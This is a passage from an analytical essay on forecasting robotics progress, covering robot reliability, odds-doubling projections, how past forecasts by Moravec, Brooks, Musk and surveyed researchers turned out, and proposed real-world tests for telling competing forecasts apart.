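When robots need only occasional help, one person can look after many of them. In Sunday's trial, humans took control for about nine minutes in 72 hours. At that rate, one operator could in principle cover about 480 robots, though fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time.

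Waymo also uses remote helpers, who advise a car when it requests help but normally leave the driving to it. In California they helped 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides, so at least 96% of rides needed no help. That rate is enough for a business if the car detects that it is stuck, stops safely and requests help, but it would be far too low if the car crashed in the other 4%. If each request took two minutes, helpers would spend a total of about 60 hours a day supporting some 44,000 rides.

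### Starship's delivery robots

A robot can work well and still spread slowly. Six years ago, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed useful, and Lee wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Lee can't say exactly why, but doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. The likely reasons are the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the labor of maintaining them, and low profit margins. In Epoch AI's survey, food delivery was still at the pilot stage, and every service operated in a small area. Wheeled delivery robots were reliable but occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

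Low margins make small faults expensive. Suppose a robot makes 15 deliveries a day and earns $2 on each. If a worker has to go out and free it once a day at a cost of $15, that uses up half its income. Cutting rescues from one a day to one a month would barely show up in a video, but it would nearly double what the robot earns after rescue costs.

Starship's business may be unusually hard to make profitable because delivering lunch pays little. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, suggested that the incentive to automate chip factories was much stronger. The same may be true of skilled trades, because a robot that could do an electrician's work would earn enough to pay for many repairs and a lot of remote help.

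### From 90% to 99.9%

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time makes a good demonstration. But if it does 200 jobs a day, it fails 20 times, and somebody has to deal with each failure. At 99.9% it fails about once every five days.

Going from 90% to 99.9% success requires the odds of success to rise from 9:1 to 999:1, a factor of 111, which takes 6.8 doublings. The table uses three doubling times from Yang and colleagues' simulated tests: 2.0 months for the record holders since June 2026, 8.5 months for all policies since December 2022, and 20.8 months for the record holders before June 2026.

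| Improvement in success rate | Doublings of the odds | At 2.0 months | At 8.5 months | At 20.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 3.2 | 6 months | 27 months | 5.5 years |
| 90% to 99% | 3.5 | 7 months | 29 months | 6.0 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 3.3 | 7 months | 28 months | 5.8 years |
| 90% to 99.9% | 6.8 | 14 months | 58 months | 11.8 years |
| 90% to 99.99% | 10.1 | 20 months | 86 months | 17.5 years |

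The last row matters for long jobs, because a robot that must get all ten steps of a job right needs 99.99% reliability on each step to reach 99.9% for the whole job. The driving record is closest to the slowest column, since METR's estimate for Tesla was also about 20 months per doubling.

There are reasons to doubt that robots in real use will improve at a rate measured in simulation. Few of the simulated results are close to 99.9% reliability. RoboDojo's 50 attempts per task are also far too few to measure reliability that high, since showing it with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Extending the trend that far also assumes that the last failures are as easy to remove as the first.

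The failures that remain as a robot becomes more reliable may well be harder to remove, because developers see fewer of them. In 1,000 attempts, a robot that is 90% reliable fails about 100 times, which gives engineers plenty of failures to study, while one that is 99.9% reliable fails about once.

Hardware also limits the success rate, however good the policy becomes. If worn parts and dead batteries spoil one job in 200, the rate can't exceed 99.5%. Real surroundings also change as a business grows, whereas RoboDojo's tasks stay the same from month to month. Waymo, for example, ran into a new kind of failure when it opened freeways to passengers.

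Even for one fleet, the rate of improvement depends on the measure. Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% farther. Collisions per mile therefore fell 42%. An increase in driving without passengers makes that fall look larger, but collisions per ride also fell 29%. Yet the cars needed remote help as often as before, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

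Jobs also differ greatly in how reliable a robot must be. Human drivers have one injury crash every 260,000 miles, or about one per 60,000 trips of the average length of Waymo's passenger trips in California. To match this, a driverless car would need to complete more than 99.99% of its trips without injuring anyone. Epoch AI thinks 90% reliability would be enough for a robot that folds laundry and cleans to open a large consumer market at around $20,000. Sunday's robot already exceeds 90% for folding, but not for cleaning. The long delay with driverless cars is therefore a poor guide to how soon robots will do chores where mistakes do little harm, though it is a better guide for wiring, cooking or lifting a patient.

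### Does the outside world limit the pace?

The strongest general argument for expecting slow progress comes from Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who questions Moravec's paradox. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss whether the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan thinks AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while performing real tasks in real organizations. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The limit is tighter where errors could do serious harm. Waymo's history fits this argument well, since its engineers learned about the construction-zone problem from cars that were already carrying passengers.

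Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that AI systems may be able to learn most of what they need from games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to gather, and transfer it to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that such transfer, or highly realistic simulations, would be strong evidence against the speed limit. The rapid improvement of language-model agents in Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests is some evidence of such transfer. But it is still far from reliable, since every system in Nguyen and colleagues' physical trials at unfamiliar sites failed most of the time.

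Cotra also asked Narayanan whether a reliable agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would change his mind. He said it would be very convincing, because cost barriers would not last long. They were talking about agents for jobs such as shopping, but Jia and colleagues' agent for robot arms is similarly slow and expensive. It attempted most tasks only five or ten times, however, so its high success rates are evidence of ability rather than reliability.

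The other reply is that the outside world limits deployment more than capability does. Cotra points out that the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, determine when the last job is automated, but that the first large effects could come much earlier. In the debate with Lee, Cotra adds that humanoids are probably held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, better software could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

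The distinction between capability and deployment is useful for robots that succeed half the time, because developers can measure and improve them in a laboratory or a simulator. It is less useful when the success rate nears 99.9%, because finding the remaining failures takes thousands of real jobs, so slow deployment also slows improvements in capability, as Narayanan's argument implies.

A large fleet could shorten this stage considerably. If 10,000 home robots each did ten jobs a day with 99.9% reliability, their developers would have about 100 failures a day to learn from. Manufacturers already build more than 10,000 humanoids in six months, but most go to entertainment, research and data collection, where they face few of the problems they would in an unfamiliar kitchen.

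## How earlier robotics forecasts turned out

Long before 2022, roboticists were predicting when machines would be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and some of those dates have now passed. The outcomes help show whether forecasters' errors came from projecting from too long a period of the past, too short a period, or something else.

### Moravec's forecast from computing power

In 2003 Hans Moravec tried to predict when future robots would arrive, based on the growth of computing power. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood fairly well what it computes. It checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A robot's computer needed a few hundred instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take more than 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He scaled this up by the weight of the brain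 relative to the retina, and estimated that matching a human brain would take almost 100 million MIPS.

A PC then ran at about 1,000 MIPS, 100,000 times too slow. But computing power per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s, compared with every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Moravec thought another 20 or 30 years at the present pace might close the gap, although doubling every year would have closed it in about 17 years.

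He also compared the progress of robots with evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to a brain like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would need another 35 years to match the 350 million years of evolution from guppies to people.

Moravec then described four generations of general-purpose robots, and allowed extra time for engineers to make use of the computers:

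| Comparable animal | MIPS | What the robot could do | Expected by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 | Almost any simple chore, if someone programmed it | 2020 |
| Mouse | 300,000 | Learn slowly from success and failure | 2033 |
| Monkey | 10 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing in simulation | 2043 |
| Human | 300 million | Reason abstractly about its work | 2053 |

Computing power grew faster than Moravec had forecast, but the robots he predicted were late. By 2020 a single graphics chip could do more than 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, about what he had estimated for a human brain, although these were simpler operations than he had in mind. The lizard generation of robots needed only 10,000 MIPS, but six years after it was due, Epoch AI could not find a robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen.

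The abilities also haven't come in the order he expected. GPT-6 Astra can work out how to arrange number blocks into the largest possible number, which seems like a task for the human generation, but it knocks over block towers while building them.

Moravec wrongly assumed that robots' abilities would follow from computing power, when robots also needed data, training methods and better hardware. The period he extrapolated from was not the problem, because one of his calculations used the latest trend in computing, the other used 20 years of robotics, and they gave roughly similar dates.

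Moravec's narrower forecasts did better. He expected that within ten years consumers would be able to afford a vacuum cleaner that could map a home, clean it while people were out and empty its own dust. Combining all of those features in one machine took somewhat longer, but manufacturers now build robot vacuum cleaners by the tens of millions. He thought the profits would pay for cleaners with arms, and then for robots that did general housework. After more than twenty years of sales, that process has barely started.

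### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot sold many of those vacuum cleaners, was far more cautious about what would follow. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks relied on 42 years of watching how quickly research, products and adoption had moved, rather than on a formula, so his predictions are a kind of long-window forecast.

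These are the main predictions about robots, with his assessments from 2025 and 2026:

| Robot | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
| Gets around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No demonstration; product dates "in real danger" |
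| Physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Very slow progress |
| Drives a taxi between any two points in part of a major American city | 2032 | Waymo has something similar, with human help |
| Drives taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Will not happen in 2027 |

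Apart from the taxi predictions, four of these dates are now settled: the two for package delivery, the laboratory date for home navigation and the date for helping elderly people. All four predictions were right by Brooks's rules, and nothing came sooner than he expected. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explains that he settled the two 2028 dates 18 months early because he saw no real progress toward either.

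A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is also correct if it never happens, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. As estimates of when the robots would arrive, the predictions were too optimistic, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, admits that he had expected more progress in eight years. The same one-sided rule makes his wider record look better than it is. Across all three subjects, Brooks (2023) counted 14 predictions as exactly right and one as too pessimistic.

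Robotaxis are the exception among the robots. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't fully count it, because remote workers help the cars and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. He later added that robotaxis were believed to need human help every few miles. According to California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars needed it about once every 200 miles, so that objection is much weaker than he thought. If the service is judged by what passengers get, Brooks's forecast was too slow.

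Brooks may also have slightly underestimated how fast Waymo would expand toward the 50 cities. He reasoned that it could double from five cities to ten in 2026 but could not then grow fivefold in a year. By late October it was in 15. It would still have to more than triple in 2027 to reach 50, so his prediction will probably hold, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

Brooks scores his own forecasts, and he sometimes gives humanoids too little credit. In January 2026 he wrote that they could not recharge themselves, although UBTech had already shown its Walker S2 changing its own batteries. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots.

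### Companies' promises

Company executives have a much worse record than Brooks on driverless cars. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled. He may be judging them as strictly as he judges Waymo, but some clearly failed. Ford aimed to bring driverless technology to market in 2021, but in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion.

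In early 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Four years later, Brooks believed the number was still zero. A software update was supposed to turn cars that Tesla's customers already owned into taxis. Production and sales could not have caused the delay, so the forecast was wrong about capability.

Tesla later set targets for much smaller fleets and missed those too. It opened a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front. In October Musk said the city would have 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November he cut that to about 60. He also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but Brooks did not find the service in any of them.

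Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, followed a similar course. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand of the robots that year and that they would be doing useful work by the end of the year. A year later he said that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Some current promises can be checked against estimates of what factories could produce. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, but only if robots can do most manual tasks by 2027. A full year's output at that rate would still not be enough, even if every robot went to an American home.

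### What AI researchers expected

Researchers have less reason than executives to exaggerate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do various tasks. Two of the tasks are worth comparing because both need a robot and both now have results.

One task was to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. The researchers' median forecast was 5.6 years, or early 2022. SpeedFolding, the best documented system of that year, was too slow and unreliable to meet that standard. By 2026 Sunday's robot was far more reliable but no faster, so the forecast was at least four years too early.

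The other task was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. The median forecast was 11.8 years, or 2028. In April 2026, Honor's humanoid ran a half-marathon at a pace that would also beat the best human time over 5 kilometers, so the median forecast was about two years too late.

Only a few dozen people answered each question, so neither miss is strong evidence by itself. But these researchers are hard to describe as generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about robots, because they expected folding to be easy and running to be hard, and the opposite turned out to be true.

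The later surveys are harder to use because the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 researchers gave 2047 as the year with an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task. When asked about every occupation, they gave 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The occupation question was about whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, but many respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

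The 2022 survey had put those dates at 2060 and 2164, so they also moved by 13 and 48 years in one year. Forecasts that shift that much so quickly can't be based on a careful extrapolation of a long record.

The researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

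### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its likely effects, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the public both expected far too little progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

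Todd's results cover mathematics and programming tests, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, company revenue and the use of AI at work. None of these involves robots, so the results can't show that people have also underestimated progress in robotics. The executives who promised driverless cars missed their target dates by far more than a year.

Todd's explanation for the errors is more relevant because it concerns which period of past progress to extrapolate from. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so these forecasts were too low. On the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September.

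Todd also misread the scale by treating small gains from low scores as negligible. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. The same mistake is easy to make with RoboDojo, where language-model agents started from scores close to zero.

### Windows, and other sources of error

Todd's cases show forecasters giving too much weight to the old record. Brooks's scorecard for 2023 contains an equally clear example of the opposite error, though it concerns electric cars. In the third quarter of 2022, American sales of electric cars were 68% higher than a year earlier and made up 6% of all new car sales. Brooks calculated that if this growth continued, the share would reach 28% in 2025. He warned that one strong quarter doesn't make a trend, but still thought 30% was plausible sometime between 2026 and 2028. The actual share in 2025 was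 below 8.5%.

Recent and longer windows have both failed, in different fields. FrontierMath measures capability, and an AI company can raise its score without building or selling anything. Electric car sales measure deployment, which depends on prices, subsidies and factories. This fits using a recent window for capability and a longer one for deployment, but two cases are not enough to establish a rule.

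Investment can move differently from both capability and deployment. The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoids would decline as companies struggled to find a market. Instead it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI now says that its doubts about deployment may still prove right, but that it wrongly assumed investors would wait for customers. The increase also matters for capability, because much of the new money pays for data and experiments.

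Brooks thinks confusion between such quantities is the main reason why technology forecasts fail. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, distinguished four processes:

| Process | Typical time, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype spreads | No general figure; AI agents took about a year to go from no bus advertisements in San Francisco to dominating them |
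| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use |

Brooks says that after a technology works in the laboratory, there is often a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so. People then wrongly assume that everything else moves at that pace. If he is right, the jump in robots' scores in simulation since June 2026 is to be expected at this stage and is weak evidence of when robots will do most physical work.

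His best example is driving. He first heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars.

The essay explains the slow cases well but gives no way to recognize a fast one in advance. When a reader asked whether these cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the usual mistake of thinking "this time is different". That is a reason to be suspicious, but it is not evidence about robots. Brooks also says he did not foresee the rapid growth in launches of one piece of hardware, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, which is growth of 38% a year.

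The worst misses in robotics seem to come from assuming that progress in one quantity will soon bring progress in another, rather than from the length of the period used for extrapolation. Moravec had the right trend in computing but overestimated what it would do for robots. Musk expected a software update to finish a job that still needed years of work on rare failures. A forecaster who uses the recent rise in simulation scores to predict useful household robots takes the same risk, even if the chosen period is a good basis for forecasting the scores themselves.

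### Forecasts made now

Some forecasters still expect a long wait even for work that needs no robot. On the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil said that AI would be able to replace remote workers in around 2045, and Tamay Besiroglu was a little more optimistic. Erdil's main reason was that each major new ability has required an enormous increase in computing power, and companies can't sustain such increases for much longer. Matthew Barnett, who founded Mechanize with them, argued for an earlier date in a separate debate with Erdil. Like Moravec, Erdil ties ability to computing power, but he arrives at a later date because he expects computing to become the constraint. His argument applies less to abilities that come from better data or training methods, which have produced much of the recent progress in robots.

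Forecasts specifically about robots are available from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of its users. In 2026 it launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. Here are some of the robotics estimates on the site between June and December:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercial robots be able to build a PC on their own? | August 2030 | 19 |
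| When could a general-purpose robot put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sell for under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | 112 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |

Most of these numbers come from so few forecasters that a handful of new ones could change them a lot. The drone estimate matches the 500 million drone deliveries a year that Amazon alone expects to make by the end of the decade, and Amazon's expectation is listed among the reasons for the estimate. Given how other companies' targets have turned out, that is a weak basis for a central estimate.

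The question about building a PC is the easiest to compare with measured progress. In Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, forecasters cite the need to handle several parts at once with millimeter precision as a reason for delay. As reasons for an earlier date, they cite standardized parts and robot models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released in April 2026.

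Suppose a robot had a 50% chance of successfully building a PC in June 2026, and that buyers would want 99%. The odds of success would have to double 6.6 times. At the pace of the best simulated policies since June 2026, that would take until July 2027. At the average pace of all policies since December 2022, it would take until early 2031, and at the pace of the best policies before June 2026, until late 2037. The estimate of August 2030 is close to the forecast based on the average pace since 2022. That estimate may be too early, because a 50% chance is a generous starting point. Epoch AI found at the beginning of 2026 that robots had only some of the skills needed to connect a PC's cables.

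The estimate for building a house is much more optimistic. Epoch AI put even furniture assembly in its lowest category, and building a house also involves heavy loads, wiring and a site that changes every day. To meet the date, robots would have to progress from that level to building a complete house in about six years, half the time Waymo took to go from a mock city to a public taxi service.

In his newest predictions, by contrast, Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. He and the Metaculus forecasters could both be right about the PC, since a robot with simple grippers and a well-designed workbench might assemble one without humanlike hands, but it is much harder to see how they could both be right about the house.

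## Observations that would tell the two forecasts apart

Disagreements like the one between Brooks and the Metaculus forecasters are easier to settle if each side says beforehand what would change its mind. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee did so in their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee debated *self-sufficient AI*, AI systems whose robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could keep running and growing if every human died. That is harder than doing most physical work, because robots would also have to make the rare repairs in every supply chain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) called it plausible within 5 to 10 years, and in the debate she said it was more likely than not within 10. Lee's median forecast was 50 years. He gave it less than a 10% chance of happening in the first 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance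 of never happening.

Asked what to watch for over the next two or three years, Cotra first mentioned robot hands. She wants to know whether robots lack good hands because nobody knows how to build them or because nobody has found it profitable, and whether $100 million would buy a great one. She also expects general-purpose robot control to improve noticeably, and would move her forecast for robots later if it stagnated. She also wants someone to work out how much of the work behind AI chips and electricity still needs people, and then track that number. She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people now.

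Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily owners can repair them. He thinks large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people gave machines bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential, because he expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest. Cotra would count automation by specialized robots as progress too.

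Part of Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on humanoids. She thinks very intelligent AI might invent some other technology, such as tiny self-replicating machines, so disappointing progress in robotics would lower her probability by only a limited amount.

Lee said a rapid takeoff in robot numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. That sign has partly appeared. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were up 347% on a year earlier. But most buyers still want humanoids for shows, research or recording training data, and such sales could grow quickly even if useful robots were decades away.

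### How much an observation can show

An observation helps to decide between two forecasts only if they give it clearly different probabilities. Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the recent-window forecast is right) / (probability if the long-window forecast is right)

Suppose a company releases a video of a robot doing a new chore. The chance of at least one such video in a year might be 0.99 on the recent-window forecast and 0.97 on the other. The ratio is 1.02, so the video should change almost nobody's mind, however good it looks. If this year's growth in humanoid shipments had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 on the same two forecasts, it would move even odds to 1.6 to 1 in favor of the recent-window forecast.

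The wording of a prediction also matters. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition. Her own expectation that robot control will improve noticeably is vague enough that almost any year's results could satisfy it. A usable test needs a number and a date, and both sides have to accept that missing that target counts against the recent-window forecast.

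### A worked example

Yang and colleagues forecast that, at the pace since June 2026, the best policy would saturate RoboDojo by January 2028, the end of their 95% interval. Extending a straight line through all record holders since December 2022 puts saturation in about 2033, though this extrapolation is not from their study.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives saturation by the end of January 2028 a probability of 0.9 if the pace since June 2026 lasts and 0.1 if progress returns to the slower line. Saturation by then would multiply the odds in favor of the faster pace by 9. Even odds would become 9 to 1 in favor, and odds of 4 to 1 against would become 9 to 4 in favor, a probability of 69%. If the deadline passes without saturation, even odds would become 9 to 1 against the faster pace.

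The result is most sensitive to the smaller probability. If it were 0.3, even odds would rise only to 3 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% in November, already well above the trained policy from which the faster projection starts, which is some reason to raise this probability. Roughly converting that score to the Elo scale would bring the slower projection's date forward to around 2030. That is still after the deadline, but one or two unusually good releases could now make up the difference. The two sides would also have to agree on whether language-model agents count, and under which rules.

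Even a clear pass would settle only part of the question. The slower line starts in December 2022, so the test compares two recent periods and provides little direct evidence about the record from 2000 to 2022. Saturation also requires only a 50% chance of success on 90% of the tasks, in a simulator.

Results on RoboDojo's physical tasks show how much work could remain. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested ten policies on 18 tasks with three kinds of two-armed robot. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts (12.8%). It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but failed every attempt at seven other tasks. Expert human operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

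That last result bears on whether robots' bodies or "brains" hold them back. For these tasks the arms are good enough, and the policies account for almost all of the shortfall, as Cotra would expect. But the operators had helped record the training demonstrations, so the benchmark contains only tasks that people can do with these arms. It also doesn't measure how long the arms last, which was Lee's main worry.

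### Five tests on real robots

The table lists five tests outside simulation. The expected results for the first three assume that the odds of success double at one of three rates: every two months, as for the best simulated policies since June 2026; every 8.5 months, as for all simulated policies since December 2022; or every two years, as for bin picking from 2015 to 2019. The bin-picking rate stands in for the long-window forecast because there is no average for all physical tasks since 2000. The expected results for the last two tests are judgments, because nobody has a long enough record to project.

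| Measure | Threshold and date | Doubling every 2 months | Every 8.5 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in folding 300 unfamiliar T-shirts under the 2022 rules | At most 5, by the end of 2027 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 11 |
| Success on RoboDojo's 18 physical tasks | 50%, by July 2027 | 90% | 28% | 17% |
| Working time between human interventions in unfamiliar homes | 8 hours, by the end of 2028 | Reached in 2027 | Reached in 2030 | Reached in about 2037 |
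| Unrelated companies that reorder at least 100 general-purpose robots for productive work | 10, by the end of 2028 | Probably met | Uncertain | Probably missed |
| Full cost of an hour's worth of human work | Below the local wage for three different jobs at one site, by the end of 2029 | Probably met | Uncertain | Probably missed |

### Old tasks under the original rules

Sunday's robot already folds shirts reliably enough to pass the first test, but the company designed and graded its own trial. A university laboratory could repeat the 2022 set-up. It should also run the old system, SpeedFolding, on the same shirts, because SpeedFolding's 80% success rate in 2022 comes from only 15 attempts. If its true rate was 90%, the slow projection would also give about five failures in 300, and the test could not tell the two forecasts apart.

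Rerunning the 2015 DARPA course would be more informative because its outcome is uncertain. Organizers could run it once with remote operators, to compare the result with the winning time from 2015, and once without them, to measure autonomy. This would be expensive, but the funder Coefficient Giving is inviting applications to study how fast robotics is advancing.

Results on old tasks can be misleading because a company can build a robot specifically for one of them. A robot with knees, wheels and tools designed around DARPA's eight tasks might set a record without being much use elsewhere. Announcing the task only a few weeks before the trial would help by leaving companies less time to design a robot around it.

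### A fixed benchmark, repeated every year

Robotics has few physical tests that stay the same from year to year. *X2Real* (2026), which introduces a simulated benchmark, explains that results are hard to reproduce because institutions use different robots, settings and procedures. It adds that institutions have too few robots to run many trials.

RoboDojo's physical track deals with much of this. Its frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. Before each attempt, an evaluator moves the objects until they match a transparent picture of the intended layout, laid over the live camera image. Developers can submit a policy remotely. A nonprofit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues say academic partners will help run it without commercial funding.

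The projections for this test treat all 18 tasks as equally hard. Their difficulty varies a lot, so the average would probably move less than the table suggests, which is why the threshold is 50% and not 90%. A result in July 2027 could show whether the pace since June 2026 carries over to physical robots, but it would hardly separate the other two rates. The projections at those two rates would differ clearly by July 2029, at 73% and 29%, so repeating the test every year matters.

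The main danger is that a developer could tune a policy to the public tasks by collecting thousands of extra demonstrations of them. Evaluators could keep a few tasks secret and check whether scores on those also rise. Cheaper hardware would allow more trials and more tasks. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), low-cost SO-101 arms working in parallel under light supervision ran seven policies on 12 tasks. They made 2,518 attempts in total, or about 30 per policy on each task, three times as many as in RoboDojo's physical track.

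### Hours between interventions in unfamiliar homes

The best starting point for the home test is a trial that Figure published in September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Robots with the same hardware and task data but no pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behavior succeeded 9% of the time.

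腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that in Figure's trial, tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, unfinished tasks earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Figure had collected no data in these homes, but it had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere. The trial therefore measured how well the robots could do familiar chores in new places with new objects.

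Suppose an attempt takes ten minutes and a person has to step in after every failure. At 56% success, the robot works for about 23 minutes between interventions. To work for eight hours, or 48 attempts, between interventions, its odds of success would have to rise from 1.3 to 47, which takes 5.2 doublings. The dates in the table are based on that number of doublings. The test should also include dishes and trash, which would make the dates later, because Figure's three chores are among those robots already do best.

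A robot can easily work for long stretches without help if its job is narrow enough. *Where Autonomy Works*, the Epoch AI survey (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Dyna's robot folded napkins for 24 hours with no human intervention, but this is little evidence of how a robot would do in an unfamiliar bedroom. A company could also lengthen the time between interventions by letting its robot do a chore badly. The test therefore has to count finished chores as well as interventions, and someone other than the manufacturer should choose the homes and inspect the results. A consumer-testing organization could do that, and so could an AI evaluator such as METR if it hired people to reset the rooms.

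### Repeat orders from paying customers

A customer's second order is better evidence than the first that a robot is worth its cost, because the customer has by then seen the robot fail and dealt with the consequences. A first order can reflect curiosity, publicity or a research budget. Preorders are even weaker evidence. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 1X takes a refundable deposit of $200 for its Neo home robot.

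BMW's plant in South Carolina may be an early case. The company tested Figure's humanoids there in 2025, and Sacra reports that Figure has since deployed 40 of its newer model at the same plant. That is well short of 100 robots, and it isn't clear on what terms BMW got them. Salvador notes that BMW also had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the plant's 5G coverage for the pilot.

Market research firms such as Counterpoint already sort humanoid shipments by use. They would only have to ask whether the customer had bought the same kind of robot before and whether it owned shares in the manufacturer. Without the second question, repeat purchases by a few of the manufacturer's own investors could be enough to pass the test. Government subsidies for purchases could also distort the result, as could long contracts that commit customers to later deliveries before the first robots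 have arrived.

A failed test would be ambiguous too. Manufacturers might sell every robot they could build to new customers and have none left for existing ones. Or businesses might buy large numbers of specialized machines and keep people for the remaining few percent of the work, as Lee expects. The test would then correctly show little demand for general-purpose robots but would not capture a large amount of automation.

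### The cost of an hour of useful work

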